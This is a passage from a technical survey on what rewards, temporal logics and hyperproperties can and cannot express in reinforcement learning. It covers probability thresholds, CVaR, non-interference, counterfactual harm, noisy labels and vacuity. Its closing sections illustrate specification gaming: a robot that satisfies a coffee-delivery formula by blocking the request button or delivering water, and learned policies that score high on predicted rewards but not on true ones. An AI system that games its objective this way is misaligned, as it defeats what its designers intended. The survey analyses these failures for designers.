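Suppose the designer wants the robot to reach the office with probability at least one half and considers any higher probability no better. The robot stands at a fork and goes left with probability q. The left path leads to the office and the right path to a sealed storeroom. The objective ranks all policies with q ≥ ½ equally and above all policies with q < ½.

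No function f of single runs gives this ranking. The value of a policy is

q f(left) + (1 − q) f(right)

If the expected value of f is the same for q = ½ and q = 1, then f(left) = f(right), so q = 0 gives the same value too. Since f can be any function, more memory or a more powerful automaton wouldn't help. Subramani and colleagues use an objective of this kind to separate functions of runs from functions of policies. The objective violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom.

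Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) puts the bound into the formula. P≥0.5[F office] is true in a state if runs from that state reach the office with probability at least 0.5. Under a fixed policy, the formula is either true or false at the start, which gives the two levels the designer wants. Bounds can also be nested, as in P≥0.99[G P≥0.5[F base]], which means that, with probability at least 0.99, the robot always has at least an even chance of getting back to its base. PCTL requires a bound around each temporal operator, so "G F base with probability at least one half" belongs to a larger logic, PCTL*.

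Another solution is to apply an outer function g after taking the expectation, so that a policy's value is g(J(π)). Here g(x) = 1 for x ≥ 0.5 and 0 otherwise. This works at the fork if J is the probability of going left. But if J is the expected discounted reward for reaching the office, a robot that always arrives can still fall below the threshold if it arrives late. The designer can avoid this by applying g to the probability that the robot satisfies F office.

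A single threshold hardly requires a new learning method, because the policy most likely to reach the office meets the threshold if any policy does. Two thresholds can conflict, for example when the robot has one parcel and the east and west offices should each have at least an even chance of getting it. Only a fair coin toss meets both thresholds. If an objective scores each run and ranks policies by their expected score, the coin toss gets the average of the scores for going east and going west, so it can't be the only optimal policy.

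### Entropy and occupancy

As noted earlier, no Markov reward expresses a preference for randomness, such as playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, an example from *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. Regularised reinforcement learning adds a term for the policy's own randomness:

J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ (R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) − αF(π(sₜ)))]

where π(sₜ) is the probability distribution over actions in state sₜ. A common choice for F is negative entropy, the sum of p log p over the actions. If all three moves have the same reward and α is positive, the uniform policy becomes the only optimal one. If a robot repeatedly chooses between a corridor worth 1 and a corridor worth 0, with α = 1, it should take the better one with probability e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.73.

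An objective can also be a function of the whole occupancy measure. Convex reinforcement learning studies the case where this function is convex, or concave if the agent maximises it. An example is the entropy of a robot's visits to different rooms, which is highest when the robot visits all rooms equally often. Maximising this entropy is different from choosing actions at random. A robot that goes round three rooms in a fixed order does not act randomly, but with γ = 0.99 its discounted visits are almost evenly divided, at 33.7%, 33.3% and 33.0%. A robot that moves at random might spend most of its time in a room whose door is hard to find.

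Visit counts are averaged over all runs. Suppose one robot divides every run equally between two rooms, while another tosses a fair coin at the start and stays in one room for the whole run. An objective that depends only on average visits to the two rooms cannot distinguish these robots, even though the second leaves a room uninspected on every run.

### Lower bounds on several rewards

A designer can also use several rewards to separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones, without ranking the policies within each group. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, calls a policy feasible if each of its d values is at least some bound cᵢ. This is enough for the exclusive-or task, where the robot should go to the office by one corridor and back by the other. With γ = 0.9, the discounted numbers of trips by the south corridor are:

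| Policy | South trips | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| north both ways | 0 | no |
| north, then south | 4.74 | yes |
| south, then north | 5.26 | yes |
| south both ways | 10 | no |

One reward gives 1 for each south trip and must total at least 2. The other gives −1 for each south trip and must total at least −8. Only the two acceptable policies in the table meet both bounds.

In general, Miura proves that suitable rewards and bounds exist exactly when no unacceptable policy has the same occupancy measure as a mixture of acceptable ones. A single reward with one bound is enough exactly when no mixture of unacceptable policies has the same occupancy measure as a mixture of acceptable ones. If all the listed policies are deterministic, multiple rewards work whenever no acceptable policy has the same occupancy measure as an unacceptable one. The proof may use a separate reward for each unacceptable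 policy, and there could be very many of these policies.

Bounds can't exclude every policy the designer might dislike. A robot that tosses a coin before each trip also has a value of 5 for south trips, so it meets both bounds, although it returns by the same corridor half the time. Its occupancy measure is the average of the two acceptable policies' occupancy measures, so whatever the rewards, it meets any bounds that both of those policies meet.

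### Adding accumulated reward to the state

One reply to the results on risk is that the state should include the reward accumulated so far, as Bäuerle and Ott proposed in 2011. If there is no discounting, the designer can then use the construction from Bowling and colleagues and give a reward of u(c + r) − u(c) for earning r, where c is the accumulated reward and u is the utility function. In the square-root example, the robot takes the sure 5 in the state (fork, 0) and the gamble in (fork, 100). Adding the accumulated reward to the state makes a history-dependent reward Markov, as adding the last action does in the corridor task.

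The same idea helps with conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction τ of outcomes. With τ = 0.5, the sure 5 has a CVaR of 5 and the gamble a CVaR of 0. For a return G, the CVaR is

max over b of (b − E[max(b − G, 0)] / τ)

where b is a target and max(b − G, 0) is the shortfall below it. For a fixed target, the expected shortfall is the expectation of a function of single runs. The agent minimises it by keeping track of how much of the target remains, and the designer then searches for the best b. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses this method for tasks of fixed length and notes that deterministic policies over states and remaining targets are sufficient.

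This reward finds a policy with the best CVaR, but it doesn't rank all policies by CVaR, and no other function of single runs does either. To see this, suppose the robot is offered the choice between the sure 5 and the gamble only half the time and otherwise earns nothing. For τ = 0.5, both plans now have a CVaR of 0. The tie requires

½ f(5) + ½ f(0) = ¼ f(11) + ¾ f(0)

which gives f(5) = ½ f(11) + ½ f(0), so f can't prefer the sure 5 in the original choice. The best target b also depends on the environment, so a designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities can't write the reward in advance.

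Variance works similarly. A return's mean minus λ times its variance equals the maximum over m of E[G − λ(G − m)²], so the designer can search over m. If the designer instead caps the variance, the robot may have to randomise. With a cap of 10, it should choose the gamble with probability about 0.33, for a mean of 5.16. Always taking the sure reward gives a mean of only 5, and always gambling gives a variance of 30.25, which is over the cap. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) finds more generally that randomised or history-based policies can improve performance when both mean and variance matter.

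The reply doesn't help with "at least one half", because accumulated reward records what has happened on the robot's current run, but whether the threshold is met also depends on how often other runs succeed.

### What dynamic programming can optimise

Dynamic programming finds a policy by working backwards from the end of a task and choosing the best action in each state. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, ask which objectives this method optimises exactly without any addition to the state. They study undiscounted tasks of fixed length and consider objectives that change continuously with the distribution of returns. The only ones that work are the expected return and the exponential utilities

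U(G) = (1/λ) log E[exp(λG)]

and objectives that rank distributions in the same way as one of these.

The proof relies on two properties. The first is a version of the independence axiom, which reduces the possible objectives to expected utilities. The second is that adding the same amount to all returns must not reverse a preference, since the algorithm doesn't know what the agent has already earned. Exponential utilities have the second property because exp(λ(c + G)) = exp(λc) exp(λG), so past earnings c only multiply each expected utility by the same positive constant. With λ = −0.1, the gamble is worth about 4.06 and the sure reward 5. If the robot has already earned 100, both values rise by 100, so it still prefers the sure reward. Quantiles, such as the median return, fail the first property.

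This result is compatible with that of Skalse and Abate, who exclude exponential utilities because they require a discounted sum of Markov rewards to equal the utility. Marthe and colleagues allow the algorithm to combine future values with logarithms and exponentials instead of averaging them. They also assume no discounting. Discounting makes the future count for less at each step, so an algorithm has to use λγᵗ in place of λ at step t, and the best policy may change with time.

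Computing the value of a fixed policy is easier than finding the best policy. For example, dynamic programming can compute the variance of a policy's return by tracking the mean and the mean square together. Marthe and colleagues show that tracking the full distribution of returns does not enlarge the set of objectives that dynamic programming can optimise exactly. They acknowledge that adding accumulated reward to the state does enlarge it, but say the resulting algorithms need much more computation in practice.

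### Optimising the distribution of returns

Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, combine the two approaches. Their algorithm tracks the full distribution of returns and adds a quantity called stock to the state. The stock starts at a chosen value c₀ and follows the rule

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ + rₜ₊₁) / γ

Dividing by γ keeps past and future rewards on the same scale. If Gₜ is the discounted return from step t onwards, then c₀ + G₀ = γᵗ(cₜ + Gₜ), so the agent can judge the whole run from its current stock cₜ and its future return Gₜ.

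For tasks of fixed length, Pires and colleagues prove that the method requires two properties of the objective. First, if one set of return distributions is at least as good as another from every starting state and stock, it must stay at least as good when the starting state and stock are random. Second, multiplying all returns by γ must not reverse a preference. Every expected utility has the first property. The second holds for the shortfall below a target and for the squared distance from a target, but not for exponential utilities when γ is below 1.

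Tasks without a time limit can cause a further problem if the utility jumps. Suppose a robot can press a button, which earns 1 and ends the run, or wait and earn 0. Its objective is the probability of a discounted return above 0. Pressing the button after any finite wait achieves probability 1, so waiting once more and then pressing always ties with pressing now. An algorithm that breaks these ties in favour of waiting produces a robot that waits for ever. Pires and colleagues rule this out with a condition that limits how fast the objective can change, although they don't know whether this exact condition is necessary. They give examples of fixed-length tasks where their method can optimise something other than an expected utility, but leave open whether it can do so in discounted tasks without a time limit.

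A designer can also use the starting stock to set the robot's target. If each apple is worth 1 and the utility is −|x|, a robot that starts with a stock of −3 should collect exactly three apples, and one that starts with −2 should collect two. Pires and colleagues used this method to train a single agent to reach a range of scores in the video game Pong.

Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, extend the method to other ways of discounting, such as hyperbolic discounting, where a reward at step t has weight 1/(1 + t). They let the policy depend on time, which also allows exponential utilities in tasks of known length. In their example, an agent on a grid chooses among six targets at different distances with different gambles. Each of the six combinations of two discounting methods and three levels of risk aversion has a different best target. With γ = 0.8, for example,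 the risk-neutral agent chooses an even chance of 70 or nothing after four moves, while the most risk-averse agent chooses a sure 20 after eight.

Moghimi and colleagues prove that, in tasks without a time limit, risk matters less and less as time passes if the utility is smooth enough. Later rewards can change the discounted total only slightly, and a smooth utility is almost linear over such a small range. An agent can therefore follow its risk preferences up to some step and then maximise expected reward, and the loss from switching is bounded.

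Learning from the enlarged state can still be difficult. According to *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026), the method of Bäuerle and Ott leads to sparse rewards, which make it hard for an agent to tell which of its earlier actions mattered. The paper proposes a different reward on the enlarged state to address this.

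## Requirements about several runs or about what could have happened

The instruction "you should always be able to return to the start" requires that a robot always have a way back, even if it never uses it. Suppose the robot moves into a storeroom and stays there. It obeys the instruction if the door still opens from the inside and violates it if the door has locked. The robot never tries the door, so its run is the same in both cases. Even a probability threshold, which depends on all of a policy's runs, can't distinguish the two cases.

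### The ability to return

Computation tree logic (CTL) can state the instruction because it describes how a system's possible futures branch. Each temporal operator comes with a quantifier over paths, either A ("on every path from here") or E ("on some path from here"). The formula

AG EF start

means that from every state the robot can reach, some path leads back to the start.

An LTL formula is true of a system if every trace of the system satisfies it. No LTL formula is true of exactly the systems that satisfy AG EF start:

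1. Take a system with two states, "start" and "away". From the start the robot goes away, and from there it can stay away or return. AG EF start is true.
2. Suppose an LTL formula φ expressed the same requirement. Every trace of this system would then satisfy φ.
3. Remove the transition back to the start. The only remaining trace is start, away, away, and so on for ever. The original system already allowed this trace, so it satisfies φ.
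4. φ is therefore true of the new system, but AG EF start is false there.

The proof uses only the fact that an LTL formula is evaluated on each trace separately, so it also applies to every automaton that accepts or rejects traces one at a time, however much memory it has. The closest LTL formula, G F start, is too strong because it requires the robot to keep returning to the start.

CTL also cannot express some requirements, such as F G base. Suppose a robot waits at its base, may make one trip to the office at any time, and then stays at its base forever. Every trace satisfies F G base. The obvious translation, AF AG base, is false because a robot that keeps waiting can still leave at any time. CTL* contains both LTL and CTL.

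A designer who uses CTL for a robot also has to decide which paths E covers. If the robot's policy is to stay in the storeroom, no path under that policy leads back even if the door opens, so E has to cover actions that the policy doesn't take. E also covers unlikely paths, so EF start holds even if the only way back works one time in a thousand and otherwise destroys the robot.

### A reward that depends on the transition function

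*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* expresses such instructions with a modal reward R◇(s, a, T), which takes the transition function T as an extra argument. For example, the reward could be 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering a state from which the robot can't reach the start.

Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can match such a requirement under any one T but, except in trivial cases, not under all of them. The trivial cases are defined as the modal rewards whose ranking of policies a single ordinary reward reproduces under every T, so whether a given modal reward is trivial has to be shown separately. The modal reward in the storeroom example is not. Compare a robot that stays at the start with one that moves into the storeroom for good. The modal reward gives them the same value in the building where the door opens and penalises the second robot in the building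 where it locks. But each robot makes the same transitions in both buildings, so an ordinary reward can't rank them equally in one and differently in the other.

A designer could add a label "can return" and use the LTL formula G can-return. The labelling function would then have to depend on the building's transitions.

An appendix to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* sketches how an agent could learn this information for itself. Alongside its main task, the agent learns V₁(s), the best value it could achieve from state s on an auxiliary task. To preserve the ability to return, the auxiliary task pays 1 for entering the start, and the main reward becomes

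R(s, a, s′) · tanh(V₁(s′))

where tanh maps positive numbers to values between 0 and 1. The reward is 0 if there is no way back. To keep away from danger, the auxiliary task instead pays 1 for entering an unsafe state, with a discount of 0.7, and the main reward is R(s, a, s′) − V₁(s′). If runs end in the unsafe state and moves never slip, the penalty is 1 when that state is one step from s′, 0.49 at three steps and 0.04 at ten.

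The agent needs a method such as Q-learning to learn V₁, because V₁ depends on what the agent could do, not on what it does. Skalse and Abate did not implement or test their sketch. The sketch requires the agent to keep exploring, so during training the agent would enter the states it should avoid. The formula with tanh also fails if the main task has negative rewards. A robot that loses 1 per step until it delivers its coffee could lock itself in the storeroom, where every later reward is 0.

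### Hyperproperties

Other requirements compare runs that the system actually produces. Suppose a robot carries either medicine or mail and takes either the north or the south corridor. A bystander who sees only which corridor it takes should not be able to tell what it is carrying. Security researchers call this requirement non-interference, which means that secret inputs must not affect what an outsider can observe.

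No set of allowed traces can express the requirement that a robot's route not reveal its cargo. A robot that always goes north meets this requirement, and so does one that always goes south. Any set that allows both robots contains all four combinations of cargo (medicine or mail) and corridor (north or south). It therefore also allows a robot that takes medicine north and mail south, and that robot's route reveals its cargo.

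Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term *hyperproperty* for such requirements in 2008. A trace property is a set of traces, and a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces. A system satisfies a hyperproperty if the set of all the system's traces is one of those sets. Every trace property P corresponds to the hyperproperty that contains all subsets of P, so removing traces from a system can never make it violate P. However, removing traces can make a system violate non-interference. For example, if a robot can carry either cargo through either corridor and the trace with medicine in the south corridor is removed, a bystander there can infer that the cargo is mail.

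Even the full set of traces doesn't always determine whether a CTL formula is true. Suppose one building has a single storeroom, where the robot can stay or leave at any step. Another has two storerooms with identical labels, and the robot can leave one but not the other. Both buildings have the same traces, but AG EF start is true only in the first.

### HyperLTL and the cost of checking it

HyperLTL, which Clarkson and others introduced in 2014, puts quantifiers over traces in front of an LTL formula. Each label names the trace it refers to. The requirement to hide the cargo becomes

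∀τ₁ ∃τ₂ ((medicine(τ₁) ↔ ¬medicine(τ₂)) ∧ G(north(τ₁) ↔ north(τ₂)))

which means that for every trace, another trace has the other cargo and the same movements. The formula ignores probabilities. A robot that takes medicine north 99% of the time and mail north 1% of the time satisfies it, although the corridor nearly always gives the cargo away.

If every quantifier is ∀, a designer can avoid the new logic by running copies of the system side by side. For two traces, each state of the combined system is a pair of original states, so 108 states become 11,664. The formula ∀τ₁ ∀τ₂ G(north(τ₁) ↔ north(τ₂)) becomes G(north₁ ↔ north₂), an ordinary safety property of the combined system. Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2025) mention this reduction, known as self-composition, in *HypRL*.

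Self-composition isn't enough for ∀∃, because τ₂ has to be chosen for each τ₁. The usual algorithm builds an automaton that reads τ₁ and guesses τ₂, then checks that the automaton accepts every trace of the system. That check involves complementing a nondeterministic automaton, which can make it exponentially larger. In the worst case, each further switch between ∀ and ∃ adds another exponential increase. Whether any system at all satisfies a given ∀∃ formula is undecidable.

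Self-composition is also less useful for learning a policy than for checking one. If an agent trains on two copies of the building and sees both, it can let the first robot choose a corridor according to its cargo and make the second robot follow. Their movements always match, but a single robot in the real building has no other robot to follow. The two robots must therefore use the same policy, and neither may see the other.

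### Experiments with reinforcement learning

Hsu and colleagues assign a separate agent to each trace variable. In their main example, τ₁ belongs to a firefighter and τ₂ to a medic. The two must stay within two cells of each other, and the medic may enter a burning cell only after the firefighter has put out the fire. The method has three steps:

1. Replace "for every τ₁ there is a τ₂" with a function that computes τ₂ from τ₁.
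2. Turn the formula into a number, as the quantitative logics do. "Distance below 3" becomes 3 minus the distance.
3. Use this number as the reward for a standard learning algorithm, and let the medic respond to what the firefighter has done so far.

HyperLTL itself lets τ₂ depend on all of τ₁, including its future, but a real medic could not know that future. The firefighter and medic also act in one shared run, so an ordinary LTL formula with labels for both could state their requirements. The quantifiers mainly determine which agent may respond to the other. The experiment therefore tests coordination rather than the comparison of alternative runs that non-interference requires.

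In another experiment, two agents had to reach their goals on four maps without colliding. Hsu and colleagues compared a standard algorithm alone, the same algorithm with a shield that blocks unsafe actions, and the same algorithm with HypRL's rewards:

| Map | Steps: alone | Steps: shield | Steps: HypRL | Collisions: alone | Collisions: shield | Collisions: HypRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 28.0 | 17.4 | 7.6 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.25 |
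| Pentagon | 36.5 | 75.2 | 11.9 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.53 |
| SUNY | 12.0 | 11.5 | 12.5 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| MIT | 41.3 | 33.5 | 23.2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

HypRL's agents took fewer steps than the shielded ones on three maps. On ISR and Pentagon, they collided slightly more often than agents trained without the formula, although the formula forbids collisions. The results varied enough between trials that the difference in collisions may be due to chance.

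On a 3 × 3 wildfire grid, HypRL's agents needed about 144 steps on average to rescue the victims, while agents trained with a hand-written reward needed 787. Still, 144 steps is a lot for a grid of nine cells.

*HyPOLE* (Rafieioskouei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to agents that see only part of their environment. An agent that has to respond to another predicts the other's path from its own observations. On a hard map in the video game StarCraft II, HyPOLE won about 60% of games, while the same learning algorithm with its usual reward won fewer than 5%. The formula encouraged the agents to hold a narrow passage, so the designer had supplied the winning tactic. Removing the part of another formula that encourages shooting reduced the win rate to almost zero.

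They also compare ∀∃ with ∀∀ in a small example. A firefighting drone and a medical drone each have two possible runs, and three of the four pairs meet the requirement. The ∀∀ version scores 0.75. The ∀∃ version scores 1, because each firefighter run has at least one medic run that meets the requirement with it. But if both drones choose their runs independently and at random, they fail a quarter of the time. The higher score is justified only if the medic can tell which run the firefighter has chosen.

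*SLICR* (Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) uses strategy logic, which quantifies over strategies instead of traces. In its example, a ship has to reach the opposite side of a 3 × 3 grid without meeting a pirate. Barriers block the way through the centre, so the ship has to go round by the left or the right, and each player sees only its own position. No single ship strategy succeeds against every pirate strategy, because the pirate can wait on the chosen route, but for every pirate strategy some ship strategy succeeds. Whether the task is possible therefore depends on the order of the quantifiers.

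*SLICR* reports improvements of up to 90% over a method that models opponents without a formula. Its learning objective averages over randomly drawn opponent strategies, which is weaker than "for every strategy" because a ship can score well on average and still lose to a few pirates every time.

### Acting only on what the agent knows

The instruction "Open the door only if you know that the room is empty" also depends on other runs. In epistemic logic, K φ ("the agent knows φ") is true at a step if φ is true at that step on every possible run that has looked the same to the agent so far. The instruction becomes G(open → K empty).

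Suppose a robot always opens the door without checking, and someone is in the room on one day in a hundred. The robot satisfies G(open → empty) with probability 0.99 but satisfies the formula with K with probability 0, because even when the room is empty, it can't rule out that someone is inside.

The two formulas agree if the designer requires them on every possible run. Suppose the robot opens the door after some sequence of observations, and G(open → empty) is true on all its runs. The robot could also have opened the door on any other run that looked the same to it, so the room must be empty on all of those runs, and the robot therefore knows it is empty. Yoram Moses calls this the knowledge of preconditions principle. The principle doesn't apply to requirements that somebody should not know something. "The bystander never knows the cargo" requires that there be other runs that look the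 same to the bystander but have the other cargo. Non-interference also requires other runs that look the same.

HyperLTL can state the door instruction with two universal quantifiers:

∀τ₁ ∀τ₂ ((open(τ₁) → empty(τ₂)) W ¬same)

where "same" means that the robot's observations on the two traces agree at that step. Two copies of the system are therefore enough to check it.

A designer can also add a program that tracks the set of states compatible with the robot's observations and supplies a label "known to be empty". The program has to remove the label when somebody could have walked in unseen, so it needs a model of which transitions are possible. It may need a lot of memory, since n states have 2ⁿ subsets. For ten rooms whose occupants come and go independently, it only has to store "empty", "occupied" or "unknown" for each room, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations.

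During training, HyPOLE evaluates its formulas on the most likely path for each sequence of observations. If the room is empty with probability 0.51, that path has an empty room, even though the agent doesn't know the room is empty. The proof that the method is correct assumes that the most likely path is always the true one, which would mean that the agent's observations leave no uncertainty.

### Counterfactual harm

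Whether an agent harmed someone depends on what would have happened otherwise. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, but only treatment 2 kills patients who would have lived without it.

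They define the harm of an action as

E[max(0, U* − U)]

where U is the person's utility after the action and U* is the utility they would have had under a default action, here no treatment. The benefit is E[max(0, U − U*)]. If survival has utility 1 and death 0, the values are:

| | Survival | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
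| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Benefit minus harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default, so an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between these treatments. Richens and colleagues instead subtract λ times the harm from the utility. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

The figure of 0.1 assumes that treatment 2 is equally likely to kill patients who would have survived untreated and patients who would have died. Its harm is 0 if it kills only patients who would have died anyway, and 0.2 if it kills only patients who would have survived. A clinical trial has the same results in all three cases, because no doctor can both treat and not treat the same patient. The transition probabilities are also the same, so CTL, HyperLTL and modal rewards cannot distinguish the cases.

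The definition therefore needs a structural causal model, which computes each outcome from the action and hidden background factors, such as whether this patient would survive untreated. If the designer adds that factor to the state, an ordinary Markov reward can express harm as a penalty of λ for each patient who dies but would have survived untreated. If the agent can't observe the factor, the designer can still give treatment 2 its average penalty of 0.1λ.

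Avoiding harm is different from avoiding risk. In another example from the paper, Alice has invested $80 and expects a normally distributed return with a mean and standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the return by up to 20, add $10 to it through a clever trade, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. If the default is to leave the investment alone, the definition gives these values:

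| Action | Mean return | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| multiply by 20 | $2,000 | $2,058 | $158 |
| clever trade | $110 | $10 | $0 |
| cancel | $80 | $31 | $51 |

An assistant that cares only about reducing risk cancels the investment, but one that avoids harm above all makes the trade, because cancelling would often cost Alice money she would otherwise have earned.

Changing the default can change which action counts as harmful. If treatment 2 is the default and its effect is independent of treatment 1's, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, the probability that a patient dies but would have survived with treatment 2. Richens and colleagues suggest using a placebo as the default when judging a medicine, and standard clinical practice when judging negligence.

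A common objection to comparing outcomes in this way is that it mishandles harm that would have happened anyway. Suppose a robot breaks a vase one second before a falling shelf would have crushed it. The owner would have lost the vase anyway, so the definition assigns almost no harm to the robot, although the robot broke the vase. Richens and colleagues reply that such cases are familiar from the philosophy of causation, and they provide a more complicated, path-dependent measure of harm for them. Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a rival definition in 2022 that requires the action to be an actual cause of the bad outcome. The robot can be counted as a cause if we hold fixed the fact that the shelf never hit the vase, since the vase would then have survived without the robot. Definitions of actual causation differ over which facts to hold fixed, so two designers with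 the same causal model can still disagree about whether the robot did harm.

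## What a correct formula can leave out of the designer's intention

LTL cannot express the requirement that a robot always be able to return to the start, but a designer who needs this requirement can switch to CTL. Switching doesn't help when the designer's formalism can express the intended task but the designer wrote down a different one. The robot can then satisfy the formula and still do something the designer didn't want.

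Sometimes the designer misreads the formula. A designer who wants every request to be followed by coffee might write request → F coffee. Without G in front, this formula covers only a request at the first step, so a robot can satisfy it while ignoring all later ones. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a multi-year study of misconceptions about LTL, warns that nothing guards against such mistakes, because a tool applies whatever property the user wrote. *STL* (2023) concludes from tests with people that temporal logic specifications are not inherently easy to interpret, and that experts overestimate how interpretable they are. A richer logic probably makes this worse, since it has more operators to misread.

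### What the labels measure

Suppose the label "coffee" is true whenever a scale in the robot's cup holder reads more than 200 grams. The formula F(coffee ∧ X F office) only requires the robot to bring something heavy enough to the office, so a cup of tap water satisfies it. Water and coffee produce the same trace, so no formula or reward machine that reads only the trace can distinguish them, however expressive it is.

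Small errors in the labels can have large effects because the robot chooses where to go. Suppose a sensor is right in 107 of the grid's 108 cells but always reports coffee in one empty cell. If going through that cell is the quickest way to earn the reward, the optimal policy goes there on every run, and every delivery fails.

Errors can also be random. Parac and colleagues give an example with coffee machines in two of the 108 cells and a sensor that is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. When it reports coffee, the probability that there really is some is

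(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

This is so low because most cells have no coffee, so false reports are about half as common as correct ones.

An agent with such a sensor can't be sure which state its reward machine is in. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of estimating the state. In one task, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but can't reliably distinguish gold from iron pyrite. Suppose it digs in a cell that it believes contains gold with probability 0.3. Digging there again doesn't make it more likely that the robot has gold, because the cell either yields gold every time or never does. But if the robot treats each dig as an independent chance, its belief that it has gold rises to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 after two digs and 0.97 after ten.

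| How the agent estimates the machine's state | Gold | Traffic light | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes the likelier value of each label as true | digs up pyrite and heads for the depot | reverses through red lights | does the chores |
| treats each step as an independent chance | digs repeatedly in the same cells | waits for green | stays outside |
| accounts for links between steps | digs in several cells | waits for green | does the chores |

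In the traffic task, the agent can't see the light while reversing. The light is usually not red, so the agent in the first row assumes it has done nothing wrong. In the kitchen task, each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already. After ten steps outside, the agent in the second row believes with probability 1 − (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.98 that any given chore is done, so it has no reason to go in and check.

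All these agents received the correct rewards during training, so the reward machine didn't cause the problem. Agents that accounted for links between steps did about as well as agents with true labels. But outside the gold task, this method needs a model trained to predict the states of one particular reward machine, and some tasks may not provide enough data to train it.

Parac and colleagues also let the agent learn the reward machine itself from uncertain labels. With sensors at 80% confidence, the lowest level they tested, agents performed well when they had to visit up to three places in order, worse with four and far worse with five. In a coffee task where all the relevant sensors were noisy, agents did better with the learned machine than with the correct, hand-written one. With the correct machine, the probability assigned to having finished the task grew a little at every step,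 which could end the episode too early. This probability grew more slowly with the learned machine. A machine that expresses the task exactly is therefore not always the best one for an agent with unreliable labels.

*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to translate instructions into reward machines and a vision-language model to label images. Of 120 generated machines, 114 were equivalent to the hand-written ones, and the other six were malformed. The instructions described clear tasks, such as putting a cube in a drawer, so the result doesn't show whether a generated machine would capture a vaguer intention.

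Agents trained with the hand-written machines succeeded 53% of the time with the model's labels and 97% with true labels in a task where a robot closes and locks a drawer and a window. On the other eleven tasks, using the model's labels made little difference. But even rare errors can matter. When 2% of the labels were flipped in two grid tasks, agents that treated every label as correct succeeded 55% and 70% of the time, compared with 79% and 85% for agents that tracked their uncertainty.

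Other work tries to avoid hand-made labelling functions. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) replaces labels with conditions on the raw observations, but a condition such as "weight above 200 grams" still tests only weight. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) trains a neural network to supply the labels from indirect feedback. If full cups always contained coffee during training, this feedback can't show whether the network has learned to detect coffee or full cups.

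In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025), agents learn labels from examples and then use them to calculate their own rewards. This worked well on most tasks. A rival method, which learned to predict rewards for whole tasks, produced robot policies that scored highly on the predicted rewards but close to zero on the true ones. The paper notes that a formal language is unambiguous only once the meanings of its labels are fixed, and that ambiguity in the labels "remains a concern".

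### Requests that never come

The formula G(request → F coffee) is true if coffee follows every request. It is also true if nobody ever makes a request, and a robot can ensure that by parking in front of the request button. Blocking the button is also the safest policy if the robot loses 1 for every unanswered request and can't always answer in time. If it instead earns 1 for every answered request, it benefits from getting people to ask more often.

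In the verification of hardware and software, a formula that is true for such an empty reason is called vacuously true. The usual definition is that a formula φ is vacuous in a system if φ is true there and some part of φ makes no difference, so that φ would stay true whatever replaced that part. If the part occurs only once, a single replacement is enough to check this. The checker replaces it with "true" or "false", whichever makes φ harder to satisfy. For "coffee", this gives

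G(request → F false)

which is equivalent to G ¬request. If this is also true of the system, the original formula was true regardless of whether the robot delivered any coffee. According to a theorem restated in *LASA* (2025), checking a whole formula for vacuity costs at most about as much as one ordinary check for each of its parts.

*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) traces the first formal definition of vacuity to work by Beatty and Bryant in 1994, which covered only conditions that are never met. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that vacuity checking has since become standard in commercial model checkers, but that the software that runs AI agents has no equivalent. In that software, a hand-written test often decides whether the agent has finished, and no tool checks whether the test passed vacuously.

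For a learning robot, the check has to cover the building and the trained policy together, because the policy prevents the requests. The check catches a robot that blocks the button from the start. It misses one that allows a single request, serves it and blocks the button from then on, because G ¬request is false for that robot. The check can also flag cases that nobody would want to change. For example, "every fire is followed by an alarm" is vacuous in a building that never catches fire. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* adds that the usual definition of vacuity can give a different verdict after an irrelevant change to the system, or when the logic gains new operators.

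Once the designer has noticed the problem, a more expressive formalism can help. The CTL formula AG EF request requires that a request always remain possible. If E covers only the paths that the robot's policy allows, this formula also rules out the robot that blocks the button after one request. A robot that blocks the button 99% of the time still satisfies the formula. To exclude that robot, the designer would have to compare the requests people make with those they would have made if the robot had not blocked the button.

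### Side effects without a label

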